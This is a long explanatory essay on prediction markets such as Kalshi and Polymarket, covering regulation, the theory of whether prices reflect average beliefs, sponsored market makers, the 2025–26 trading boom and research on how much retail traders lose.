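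Selig similarly said in March 2026 that the CFTC would not decide which products people may trade and would concentrate on fraud and manipulation (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Chief Just Said "We Do Not Decide What You Should Trade"*). FIA's *CFTC chair pushes future proof derivatives oversight* reports that he wants the "minimum effective dose of regulation". His December proposal is consistent with this, because it restricts how companies sell the contracts but leaves adults free to buy them.

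The entertainment argument holds only if customers know they are spending money on entertainment, as they do when they buy a concert ticket. Someone who buys an "asset class" in a brokerage app after seeing an advertisement with invented profits may think they are saving for a house. People who want to leave adults alone therefore have good reason to support honest advertising and published loss figures, even if they oppose bans.

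Supporters of light regulation also warn that strict rules would send customers to offshore sites with no protections. Some past cases support them. Intrade had many American customers without an American license, and after the European restrictions of 2018, ESMA warned that some CFD firms were offering to move customers to affiliates outside the EU. But a ban also makes illegal sellers easier to recognize. The FCA expected its ban on binary options to reduce fraud as well as losses, because authorized firms could no longer sell them to the public.

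Some rules are more likely than others to push traders to unlicensed foreign exchanges. Few people would open an account with one, often using cryptocurrency, to avoid reading a warning about losses. If Kalshi closed its sports contracts to people under 21, a 19-year-old determined to bet on tonight's game might open such an account, although many others would probably wait until they turned 21.

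## The case that they are forecasting tools which speculators pay for

Many of the economists who promoted prediction markets cared less about the traders than about everyone else who could read the prices. Robin Hanson of George Mason University compares the markets with journalism and academia in the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*. All three collect, summarize and pass on information. Newspaper readers often pay for their news, but traders pay for a market's forecast and everyone else reads it free. On this view, someone who loses $50 on an inflation contract has helped to fund a public forecast.

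In 2008, 22 social scientists, including four Nobel-winning economists, urged the US government to ease its restrictions on prediction markets, as Bürgi and colleagues recount. The signers included Hanson, Arrow and Shiller, as well as Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, who did much of the early research. They wanted regulators to protect small nonprofit exchanges, which would have been very different from today's Kalshi, with a limit of perhaps $2,000 a year per person, no brokers and probably no sports.

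Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, wrote that in an efficient market, nobody could improve on the price as a forecast by adding polls or other information. The market could be efficient even if some traders were irrational, as long as rational traders set the price. But a price comes from people buying and selling, and it isn't obvious why it should equal a probability.

### When a price equals the average belief

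Suppose a trader has wealth w, thinks the chance of an event is q, and can buy Yes contracts at price p. Buying x of them leaves the trader with w + x(1 − p) if the event happens and w − xp if it doesn't. If the trader has logarithmic utility, the attitude to risk assumed earlier for the contractor hedging against a shutdown, they choose x to make this as large as possible:

q ln(w + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) ln(w − xp)

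Setting the derivative to zero and solving for x gives

x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

A negative x means buying No. The trader buys nothing if the price matches their belief, and buys more if the gap is wider or if they have more money.

Every Yes contract needs a matching No, so the price must settle where everyone's x adds up to zero. The bottom of the fraction is the same for everyone and drops out. What remains is

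p = (sum of w × q) / (sum of w)

The price is therefore the average belief, with each person's belief weighted by their wealth. Three traders show how this works:

| Trader | Wealth | Belief | Contracts bought at 60 cents for Yes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $1,200 | 80% | 1,000 Yes | $600 |
| Ben | $600 | 50% | 250 No | $100 |
| Carla | $600 | 30% | 750 No | $300 |

The simple average of their beliefs is about 53%, but the price is 60 cents because Ana has as much money as the other two together.

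Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, suggest that this weighting could improve the forecast, since people who are often right should grow richer. If the event happens, Ana will have $1,600, Ben $500 and Carla $300. If they hold the same beliefs about the next event, its price will be 67.5 cents. Ana's greater influence on the price improves the forecast if she is a good forecaster, but not if she was just lucky. On a retail exchange, most customers probably earned their money elsewhere, so their wealth is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

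The average belief is a good forecast only if people's mistakes cancel out. They tend to cancel if each trader has a separate, imperfect piece of evidence. If they have all read the same misleading poll, averaging their beliefs doesn't remove the error.

### Manski's objection

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, pointed out in 2004 that the result depends on how people bet. In the final version of his paper, *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2005), he considered traders who care only about expected profit. Anyone who thinks the chance is above the price stakes their whole budget on Yes, and anyone who thinks it is below stakes everything on No.

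Let p be the price of a Yes contract in dollars, and let s be the share of the money held by people who think the chance is above p. For each dollar in the market, they buy s/p Yes contracts and the others buy (1 − s)/(1 − p) No contracts. These numbers match only if s = p. So a price of 60 cents shows that the owners of 60% of the money think the chance is above 60%, but not how far above.

The average belief could then be anywhere between 36% and 84%. At the low end, 60% of the money belongs to people who put the chance just above 60%, and the rest to people who are sure the event won't happen, so the average is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. At the high end, 60% of the money belongs to people who are certain it will happen, and the rest to people who put the chance just below 60%, so the average is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 84%. In general, a price p fits any average belief between p² and 2p − p².

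If Ana, Ben and Carla bet this way, with the same beliefs and money, the price would be 50 cents instead of 60.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper something of a red herring, because supporters had claimed that the price was a good predictor, not the average belief, and Manski hadn't offered a better way to combine what people know. This reply is strong where similar contracts have a long record of accurate prices, but less helpful for a new kind of contract, where people have little except theory for interpreting the price.

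Others answered Manski on theory. Few people stake everything on one contract, and economists measure this caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. The coefficient is 0 for Manski's traders and 1 for traders with logarithmic utility. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) notes that typical estimates for real people are between 0.5 and 1.5. It finds that in this range, prices are close to the average belief as long as beliefs cluster around one value.

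Wolfers and Zitzewitz similarly found that the price was usually within one percentage point of traders' average belief when they assumed those beliefs were spread evenly over 10 points. The gap grew when traders disagreed more. Manski's range is much wider because it allows for extreme splits, such as a market divided between people who are certain and people who are doubtful.

They also tried their models on the 2004 presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents on the exchange Tradesports, and polls found that about 62% of the public expected him to win. From those two figures, and under various assumptions about how cautious traders were and how widely their beliefs varied, they estimated that traders on average gave Bush a 54% to 59% chance of winning. Manski's formula alone would allow anything from 30% to 80%. The narrower range assumes that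 traders held much the same beliefs as the public, which nobody had checked.

However, He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, proved that only logarithmic utility, a particular attitude to risk, guarantees that the price equals the average belief whatever people believe. When beliefs are spread evenly around their average, traders less cautious than this push prices toward 50 cents, and more cautious traders push them away from it. The push toward 50 cents is one possible cause of the favorite–longshot bias, in which contracts on unlikely events cost too much and those on likely events slightly too little.

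These models also assume a single price, while a real order book has one price for buying and another for selling. In the inflation market of May 2025, takers could buy Yes at 32 cents or sell it at 28, so even a perfect model would have given a range of 4 points.

### Hedgers and tied-up money

So far the traders have had nothing at stake except their contracts. Hedgers do, and their demand can move the price away from what anyone believes. He and Treich give a formula for traders with logarithmic utility. If each has wealth w and would gain D from the event (a negative number for a loss), and their average belief is m, then

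p = wm / (w + D(1 − m))

Suppose that everyone in a market on a government shutdown has $100,000, puts the chance of a shutdown at 25% and would lose $10,000 if one happened. The price settles at about 27 cents, because they all want protection against the loss. If they had only $20,000 each, it would be 40 cents. But if just one in ten of the traders with $100,000 faced that loss, the price would be 25.2 cents, barely above their 25% estimate.

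Known hedgers account for a tiny part of trading, so the gap between a contract's price and the probability traders assign to the event is probably small for most contracts. It could be larger for recession contracts, because a recession would hurt many traders at once. The price would then overstate how likely traders think a recession is.

Tying up money creates another gap between a contract's price and the event's probability. Suppose an event is certain to happen, and a contract that will pay $1 in a year costs 97 cents. A buyer earns 3 cents on 97, or 3.1%. If a savings account pays 4%, nobody has a reason to buy the contract unless its price falls below about 96.2 cents. Someone who reads the 97-cent price as a forecast will see a 3% chance that the event won't happen, even though no trader believes that.

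Impossible events can look possible for the same reason, because Yes costs about 3 cents when No costs 97. This error grows with the time left on the contract. If a contract has two years to run and safe interest is 4% a year, a candidate with no chance of becoming president could trade at up to 7.5 cents before betting against them earned more than safe interest.

Bürgi and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Page and Clemen, which found that Intrade's prices were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones when the market still had well over ten days to run. The study found no significant mispricing near the closing date.

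Exchanges can shrink the gap by paying interest on open positions. At Kalshi's rate of 3.50%, the contract that is certain to pay out would earn a buyer at 97 cents about 6.6% over the year, so traders who qualify for the interest would have good reason to buy until the price was close to a dollar. On an exchange that pays no interest, such as Polymarket US, the whole gap can remain.

### Why informed traders need someone to trade against

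Someone who spends a week studying a drug trial before trading on the result wants to be paid for the work, and the money has to come from other traders. Suppose people who trade for fun buy 10,000 Yes contracts at 5 cents more than each is worth. A well-informed trader who takes the other side can expect to make $500. If the research costs $2,000, it is worth doing only if the people trading for fun buy more than 40,000 contracts.

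Without such people, trading could stop altogether. If all traders were rational, traded only for profit and knew this about one another, an offer to sell Yes at 60 cents would suggest that the seller had reason to think it was worth less, so nobody should accept. Economists call this the no-trade theorem. Real traders are often overconfident, so some trading would continue, but each trader would still have reason to fear that the other side knew more.

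Hanson calls people who trade on information wolves and everyone else sheep. The sheep include people who are saving for retirement or hedging, so they aren't necessarily foolish. More sheep attract more wolves, who bring information. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the same point using sharks and minnows.

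This complicates the idea of a wise crowd, because many of the people who pay for the forecast add no information to it and contribute by losing money to people who do.

### Savers, gamblers and sharps

Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, that markets on most serious questions would never attract enough uninformed money. Savers stay away because the contracts don't grow in value as shares do, and gamblers prefer quick results on subjects they already enjoy. The professionals, whom the essay calls sharps, then have only each other to trade against.

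Tennis betting showed how much gamblers care about getting a quick result. In late March 2024, bettors had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer and £227,421 on a match then in progress at the Napoli Cup, a minor tournament. A contract on economic growth five years from now takes longer to settle than either bet and is much less exciting.

Market size also matters to professionals. A trader with a 1% advantage in a $1 billion market can make more than one with a 10% advantage in a $50 million market. If buying $100 of contracts pushes a price from 50 cents to its correct level of 60, the trader who corrects it earns only a few dollars.

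Many supporters blamed American law for the lack of trading. Whitaker and Mazlish countered that markets on economics and science are rare even in Britain, where betting on elections has long been legal. At the time, British bettors had about £12 million at stake on the US presidential election, roughly what they usually bet on a single cricket match.

My Awesome Newsletter's *Response to "Why prediction markets aren’t popular"* (2024) objected that people trade derivatives on the weather and on stock market volatility despite the same drawbacks. Whitaker and Mazlish had already considered similar cases, such as options and currencies, and attributed their success to gamblers and hedgers. Their argument depends on whether enough people need to hedge a given event. They suspected that few investors want protection against a new law or a court nomination, because investors can hedge its effect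 on share prices instead. Hedging through share prices can fail, as it did for Goldman Sachs's clients in 2016.

### A sponsor who pays for the forecast

Hanson proposes instead that the people who want a forecast should pay for it. A sponsor puts up money for a particular question, and traders compete for that money by making the price more accurate. In *Issues In Information Market Design*, Hanson prefers this to subsidizing uninformed traders, because it attracts the same research without adding their mistakes to the price.

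The sponsor's money goes into an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade. One person who knows something can then trade with the program, even if nobody else is interested in the subject. Hanson developed the method in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) and *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p₁, and holds the position until the end, makes

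b × ln(p₁/p₀) if the event happens

b × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't

The sponsor chooses b, which sets the size of the rewards. Suppose b is $1,000 and the price starts at 50 cents. A trader who thinks the event has an 80% chance moves the price to 80 cents, and will gain $470 if the event happens or lose $916 if it doesn't. If the 80% estimate is correct, the average gain is $193. Stopping short of 80 cents or going past it would earn less on average, so traders do best by moving the price to match their own estimate.

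The next trader profits only by moving the price from 80 cents to a more accurate one. However many people trade, the sponsor can lose at most $693 (b × ln 2).

Whitaker and Mazlish doubted that many sponsors would come forward, because anyone can read a public price and each potential sponsor has a reason to wait for another to pay. They also argued that a subsidy has to reward a whole crowd rather than one team of consultants. Hanson's method partly answers the second point, since a bigger crowd doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum cost, but the crowd has to share a fixed sum. In the example, a trader who correctly improves the forecast from 60% to 63% earns an average of $1.89. A sponsor could increase that reward by raising b, but few people would act differently at 63% than at 60%, so the extra accuracy may not be worth buying.

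A company can avoid the free-rider problem by keeping its market private. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have run only small trials of internal markets, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026). Whitaker and Mazlish take the rarity of subsidized markets as a sign that organizations already get the information they need from analysts and consultants. Hanson thinks that new ways of making decisions spread slowly because they threaten the people in charge. Both explanations fit the facts, and only more trials could distinguish between them.

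Hanson's critics and supporters also disagree about what counts as a failure. Economists including Wolfers and Zitzewitz wrote that prediction markets sometimes fail because they lack uninformed traders. In *Prediction Markets "Fail" To Mooch*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that this only means nobody gets the information for free. A forecasting method hasn't necessarily failed just because no one will pay for its forecasts.

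He thinks sponsors would get the most value from forecasts that bear directly on a decision. Suppose a contract on a candidate winning a party's nomination trades at 20 cents, and one on the same candidate becoming president trades at 12. Dividing 12 by 20 gives the candidate a 60% chance of winning the presidency if nominated. If a rival's prices are 30 and 15 cents, the rival's chance is 50%, so the party might do better by nominating the first candidate.

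The comparison can mislead, because the party might nominate the first candidate only in a year when anyone from that party would win. Hanson also warns that prices may not reflect what traders know if traders suspect that the decision makers know more. He suggests letting the decision makers trade too, and relying only on the prices just before they decide.

### What the boom has changed

Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket grew roughly fivefold between September 2025 and April 2026, to $24 billion, according to the Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). Whitaker and Mazlish had said they hoped prediction markets would grow dramatically but didn't expect it, even if all the legal barriers disappeared.

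They were largely right that gamblers would want events that settle quickly, but wrong about how many gamblers would come. Exchanges found an almost endless supply of such events, starting with sports. In *Prediction Markets Need Prestige*, Hanania concludes that the boom disproved the essay's main thesis but supported its larger points, since people still bet little on fundamental questions such as which economic policies produce growth.

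The Asterisk essay tried to measure how much of the new trading produces useful forecasts. Its author, who runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, used AI tools to search about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to early March 2026 for those that could help someone monitor a risk, interpret the news or plan for a new policy, and found only 6,797.

| Potentially useful markets | Around the November 2024 election | Early 2026 |
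|---|---|---|
| Total trading per month | $534 million | $466 million |
| Average per market | $2.3 million | $1 million |
| Median per market | $81,000 | $42,000 |

Trading on useful questions had therefore fallen slightly while total trading rose sharply. The count depends on one person's judgment of which questions are useful, and his company sells a competing source of forecasts. It also ends before the rapid growth in Kalshi's trading outside sports later in 2026, although cryptocurrency speculation may account for much of that growth.

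People seem to follow some of the useful markets. The essay found 2,821 that track risks such as military strikes or bank failures, with $3.8 billion of trading in total, and journalists increasingly cite their prices. Other useful markets mostly repeat what existing markets show. Among contracts that help people interpret economic news, 85% of the trading was on US interest rates, which futures traders already forecast.

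Hanson isn't troubled by the gambling. He compares gamblers to people who buy hot dogs when you want a ham sandwich. They don't stop you from getting your sandwich, and they may make the bread cheaper. Sports bettors have helped pay for exchanges, legal battles and professional market makers, which could also benefit a contract on vaccine safety. But cheaper trading doesn't give anyone a reason to research vaccine safety. Hanson says the industry is "a long way" from his goal, because its income comes from people who want to trade rather than people who want to know something.

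Other long-time supporters are less comfortable. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the boom to a wish that comes true in the wrong way, and mentions a market where people traded $686,000 on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week. The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* reports that Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks exchanges that depend on people losing money will end up encouraging uninformed trading. He would like hedgers to replace the gamblers, because hedgers get protection against risk for the money they lose. The Defiant's *Vitalik Calls Out Prediction Markets* reports that Polymarket's growth in early 2026 came partly from five-minute contracts on cryptocurrency prices, which give researchers almost no time to discover anything.

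A prediction market draws little trading when its subject attracts neither gamblers nor a sponsor, as happened with Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19. In 2021 the exchange offered weekly questions on cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended. Trading averaged $8,000 per question, and an article in Asterisk found no sign that a hospital system or public health agency used the prices.

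## Whether ordinary traders can expect to make money

Most individual customers of prediction markets lose money. Speculators' losses pay for the forecasts, and published estimates of those losses range from about 1% of the stake to more than 30%, partly because researchers have averaged different things. Someone who accepts the prices on offer can expect to lose roughly 5% of what they stake on a contract priced near 50 cents, and considerably more on very cheap contracts.

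### Returns on Kalshi contracts to April 2025

Bürgi and colleagues, economists at University College Dublin, studied Kalshi's trading records from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They kept contracts that were open for at least 24 hours and attracted at least $1,000, which left 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events. They recorded each contract's last price before the market closed and its price at 24-hour intervals for up to ten days before that. Counting both the Yes price and the No price of each trade, they had 313,972 prices. They then calculated what a buyer at each price would have made by holding the contract until it settled.

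The average return was about −20%. Contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average, while those above 50 cents made small gains. This pattern, called the favorite–longshot bias, appeared in every year and every category, though it was weaker in politics and entertainment, and somewhat weaker in the first four months of 2025 than in 2024. Heavy trading didn't remove it.

Makers lost 9.64% on average, and takers lost 31.46%. Makers got better prices and, at the time, paid no fee. They also bought fewer of the worst contracts, those costing 10 cents or less, 56.5% of which went to takers. Makers who paid 50 cents or more earned an average of 2.6% within ten days.

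Bürgi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people slightly overrate unlikely events. Each person's estimate is pulled about 9% of the way from the true chance toward 50%, so on average people put a 5% chance at about 9%. They also disagree. Those with the most extreme views accept a price already on offer (takers), while those with milder views post an offer and wait (makers). Takers therefore overpay more than makers.

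Without the pull toward 50%, the model would predict that makers earned their best returns on cheap contracts, but they lost money on them. But the researchers chose the model's numbers to match the returns it was meant to explain, so the close fit shows only that a small misjudgment would be enough to produce those returns. People who enjoy cheap contracts as they enjoy lottery tickets could produce much the same losses without misjudging anything.

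Bürgi and colleagues suggest three reasons why professionals hadn't competed away a return of 2.6% in under ten days: the markets were small, the bets were risky, and nobody had published the pattern. Market size is the most convincing reason. People had staked a median of $8,982 on each contract, counting both sides, so a large firm could not have invested much. Risk is a weaker explanation. The standard deviation of the return was 33% on one contract, but spreading money evenly over 1,000 unrelated contracts would cut it to about 1%.

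### How a cheap contract distorts the average

In a later study of Kalshi's trades, published on his own website in 2026, Jonathan Becker found that takers' average excess return was −1.12%. This figure compares what their contracts paid with what the prices implied, before fees. It can be right even if the much larger loss of −31.46% is also right.

Becker found that contracts priced at 5 cents won 4.18% of the time. If 10,000 people each bought one and 10,000 others took the No side at 95 cents, the Yes buyers would together lose $82 on average, before fees, and the No buyers would gain the same amount.

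| | Yes at 5 cents | No at 95 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Money staked | $500 | $9,500 |
| Number who win | 418 | 9,582 |
| Total payout | $418 | $9,582 |
| Gain or loss | −$82 | +$82 |
| Return on the money staked | −16.4% | +0.9% |
| Return of the median buyer | −100% | +5.3% |

The price was wrong by less than one cent. The average return is −7.8% if the two contracts are weighted equally, but zero if each of the $10,000 is weighted equally. The median Yes buyer lost everything. If the Yes buyers were takers on Kalshi who bought a hundred contracts at a time, the fee would increase their overall loss to 21.7%.

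Two-thirds of the prices in the Dublin study were either at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents, so an average that counts every price equally depends heavily on contracts like this one. A customer would have lost 20% only by staking the same amount at every price in the study. Few people trade that way. Anyone who puts most of their money into contracts near 50 cents should expect a much smaller percentage loss.

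### The total that takers have lost on Kalshi

The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that takers on Kalshi lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 15, 2026. The institute is a progressive think tank that wants urgent regulation of prediction markets. Its researchers analyzed more than 400 million trades with a total volume of over $32 billion. The loss is about 1.8% of that volume, or roughly $1.40 on an average bet of $75.20.

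That is close to Becker's figure. (In summarizing earlier research, the institute writes that wealth moves from makers to takers, which is backwards and contradicts its own estimate.) The 1.8% probably leaves out most of the fees, because Kalshi's standard fee on a 50-cent contract is already 3.5% of the stake. Adding the two gives a loss of about 5.3% for a taker who buys near 50 cents, but this is rough because the 1.8% is an average over contracts at all prices.

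Anyone can accept an offer, so the takers the institute calls "retail traders" are not all ordinary customers. A professional firm that sees news first will often take an old offer before the maker can cancel it. If professional takers made money, ordinary takers lost more than $583.5 million. Some makers are also ordinary customers who posted an offer on their phone, and the total doesn't include their results.

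The institute also argues that when retail traders made money, it was mostly on the biggest bets. Its evidence is that 63.2% of takers' revenue went to the 6.3% of orders worth at least $200. This doesn't show that big bets did better, because big orders account for a large share of the money staked and would collect much of the revenue even if every order had the same chance of winning.

Sports accounted for $371.6 million of the losses, or 64%, over nearly 280 million trades, which is about $1.33 a trade. Customers lost over $100 million on what Kalshi calls exotics, a category that includes most combinations. They made just over 18 million of these trades, so they lost at least $5 on each. If they staked the average $75.20 per trade here too, they lost about 7% of their stakes. Combinations tend to attract smaller stakes, so the true percentage is probably higher.

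The sports business publication Sportico reported on May 13 that retail bettors lost $117 million on Kalshi's combinations between January and April 2026. Its data came from Dune, Kalshi's official partner, which published Kalshi's trading records. Two days later Dune closed public access to the records, and now charges $40,000 for them. Dune denies that the closure was connected to the article. Kalshi still offers the records through its own data service, but the Roosevelt Institute says there are too many for an ordinary computer to handle.

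### Comparison with sportsbooks

According to the investment bank Citizens JMP, the median customer loses 8% of the money staked on prediction markets, compared with 5% at sportsbooks. Only customers who had traded more than $500,000 made money as a group.

| Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | Every price counted equally, both sides | Bürgi and colleagues |
| −31.46% | Every price a taker paid counted equally, after fees | Bürgi and colleagues |
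| −1.12% | Takers' payouts compared with the prices they paid, before fees | Becker |
| −1.8% | Takers' total loss divided by total trading | Roosevelt Institute |
| −8% | The customer in the middle of the ranking | Citizens JMP |

The median customer's return can easily be lower than the average return per dollar. A few very large traders put in much of the money, and they lose little or make a profit. They raise the average return per dollar but hardly affect the median, which counts every trader equally.

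The Roosevelt Institute concludes that people lose more on prediction markets than in other forms of gambling, but the evidence for that is thin. Kalshi has disputed the data behind a stock analyst's similar claim, and customers differ between products in age and in what they bet on. The institute also mentions that Nevada's slot machines keep 6.55% of the money people put in, but that is an average over all the money and shouldn't be compared with a median.

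The difference is smaller between similar bets. A sportsbook that charges $110 for an even chance of winning $100 keeps 4.5% of the stake on average, slightly less than the estimated 5.3% that a taker loses on Kalshi. A customer who posts offers on Kalshi and waits might do better than at a sportsbook, but one who buys five-leg combinations would probably do badly at either.

### Winners and losers on Polymarket

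Polymarket's international exchange records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow every account. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) analyzed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026, with a total volume of $67 billion. They found that the top 1% of profitable users made 76.5% of all profits.

This figure refers to the top 1% of profitable users, but others often shorten it to "the top 1% of users", which understates how concentrated the gains are. If 30% to 40% of users made a profit, the top 1% of that group is only 0.3% to 0.4% of all users, or between 7,000 and 10,000 of the 2.48 million accounts. The Wall Street Journal separately analyzed more than a million accounts and found that 0.1% of them took 67% of the profits.

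The $67 billion is also larger than the amount people spent. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, added up the prices buyers paid in the same 588 million trades and got $24.63 billion. The $67 billion appears to be notional volume.

Published figures for the share of users who lose money range from about 60% to 71%, and several come from the same researchers.

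| Share who lost money | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 70.8% | An earlier version of the study, with trades to October 2025 | Edelstein |
| 69% | The later version, with trades to March 2026 | Finance Magnates |
| About 60% | An interview with three of the researchers, August 2026 | Investments & Wealth Review |
| About 70% | A separate count of 1.7 million accounts, realized losses only | DeFi Rate |

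The first two come from Edelstein (2026), *Study: You Are Almost Certainly Not Making Money At Polymarket*, and Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading the Odds*. They differ mainly because an update to the study added five months of trades and many new users. With that update, the top 1%'s share of the gains fell from about 84% to 76.5%.

The 60% figure follows from a statement in Investments & Wealth Review that about 40% of users made a profit, and it is probably based on a different measure of profit. The researchers' public dataset, *Polymarket Users* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026), contains several measures. One counts open positions at their current price, another counts only markets that have settled, and another subtracts half a cent per contract for the bid–ask spread. Many people have traded so little that their total profit or loss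 is close to zero, so subtracting half a cent per contract can turn a small profit into a small loss.

Most of the losses are small. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket’s Loss Statistics Hide a Different Reality* reports that 63.5% of the accounts it counted had lost less than $1,000, and that only about 140 had lost more than $1 million. If about 70% of the accounts lost money, then 6% or 7%, or over 100,000 accounts, lost $1,000 or more. That agrees with a separate Bloomberg analysis described in Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*.

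One person can trade through several accounts, or wallets. The French trader who staked more than $30 million on Trump in 2024 did, so his one correct judgment appears in the data as several big winners. Some accounts trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe flagged 17.7% of wallets because they traded mostly with one or two others, though the test also catches anyone who made only one trade.

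If a few accounts do most of the trading, a few accounts will make most of the profits even when every result is determined by chance. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of Polymarket wallets accounted for 79.2% of financial participation, so extreme concentration of profits doesn't by itself show that the winners are skilled.

### Posting offers and accepting them

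Summaries of the Polymarket study conflict on what winners do differently. According to its abstract, successful traders post offers (limit orders), while unsuccessful ones accept other traders' offers. According to the *Investments & Wealth Review* interview, the biggest winners and the biggest losers both post offers.

Among ordinary users, those who post offers do better on average. Edelstein reported that, in the earlier version of the study, people who only posted offers were about 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than others. The biggest winners and losers in dollars are the people who trade the most, and most of them are market makers, who vary in skill.

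Using limit orders is not enough to make money. The abstract describes winners' offers as ones that "resolve favorably relative to realized outcomes", meaning that the contracts they bought paid more than they cost. Suppose someone posts an offer to buy Yes at 40 cents on a football team and stops watching the market. If the star player is injured, a faster trader will sell to them at 40 cents when the contract is worth 25. If nothing happens, the offer may never fill. Market makers avoid such losses by constantly updating their prices, which a person with a job can't do.

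Cheap contracts, or long shots, lose money even for buyers who post their own offers. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that long shots on Polymarket lost money for buyers at every level of experience, and in markets that charged no fee. People who had bought long shots most often did no worse than other buyers, so the losses don't come from a small group of habitual buyers.

The size of these losses depends greatly on how they are averaged. On Polymarket, an event such as the 2024 presidential election contains many separate markets, one for each candidate.

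| What the researchers counted equally | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each market | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar | −19.35% | +0.83% |
| Each event | +4.09% | +0.39% |

Long shots did worse in events with many markets, and worse still in the events where people spent the most on them, so they lost money on average when each market or each dollar counts equally but made money when each event does. The −19.35% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%. Long shots in politics had clear losses of 46% per dollar, but cheap sports contracts may have made or lost money, so the claim that long shots always lose isn't firmly established for sports on Polymarket.

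People also spent only $273.6 million on cheap contracts, 1.2% of the total, and a 19.35% loss on that is about $53 million over more than three years. The Wall Street Journal found that fewer than 2,000 accounts had made almost $500 million since November 2022. Most of that must have come from mistakes on contracts at ordinary prices, so people can lose money even if they never buy cheap contracts.

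### Luck and skill

One test of skill is whether traders who have done well continue to do well. Akey and colleagues found that monthly results on Polymarket persisted only modestly, and they warn that even this may not reflect skill. For example, losing traders often quit, which can make those who remain look more consistent than they are. The researchers also think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits.

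crypto.news' *Polymarket’s smart money is just 3% of users, study finds* describes a more direct test. Researchers took each account's past trades and randomly swapped buying and selling, 10,000 times. If an account's real profit was much higher than the profits from these random versions, its owner probably knew something. Only 3.14% of accounts passed as skilled winners, and only 12% of the top earners were among them. When the researchers checked the lucky winners on a different sample of events, about 60% had lost money.

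A customer who is $2,000 ahead after a good month therefore has little reason to think they have found a method that works. Past profits are also a weak reason to copy other traders. An exchange's list of top earners mostly shows who has made the most money so far, and on these figures nearly nine out of ten of the traders on it have no detectable skill.

### Customers' results on Kalshi

As of July 2026, Kalshi did not publish results by customer (Pew Research Center, 2026). But according to the Roosevelt Institute, the company has acknowledged that almost three times as many of its customers lose money as make it. That would mean about a quarter of them are ahead, a smaller share than in any published count for Polymarket.

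The one detailed exception comes from Kalshi, which gave anonymous records of its 2024 election trading to two professors, Harry Crane of Rutgers University and Koleman Strumpf, co-author of the history of Wall Street election betting. They reported the results in October. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) grouped about 190,000 customers by how many trades they made in the month before the election.

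| Number of trades | Share of customers | Share of trading | Return on the amount traded, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Only the most active 0.2% of accounts, a few hundred in all, made money as a group. Their 1.5% gain is a share of everything they bought and sold, so it could be a very high return on the money they deposited.

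The 55.9% loss in the top row largely reflects the election result. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, who lost, and they would have made a large profit if she had won. The next two rows are better evidence of what traders can expect. Customers who made between 2 and 100 trades put more money on Trump than on Harris in the main presidential contracts, and they still lost almost 10% of what they traded across all the election markets.

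Between 39% and 45% of all customers finished in profit. About 30% of those with more than 100 trades did, compared with roughly half of those who made 2 to 10. Trading more doesn't seem to make a typical customer profitable. The heaviest traders made money as a group because the winners among them won more than the others lost.

Crane and Strumpf also separated traders who held positions on both sides of a contract from those who backed one side. In the most active group, 92% of the trading came from people who held both sides. They were mostly buying and selling around the price, as a market maker does, instead of trying to guess who would win.

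### Comparison with day traders

Prediction market customers do about as badly as day traders in shares and futures. For *Day Trading for a Living?* (2020), Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti followed everyone who began day trading in Brazil's stock-index futures between 2013 and 2015. Of the 1,551 who continued for more than 300 days, 97% lost money and 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage. In Taiwan, Brad Barber and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of day traders could reliably earn more than the market after costs.

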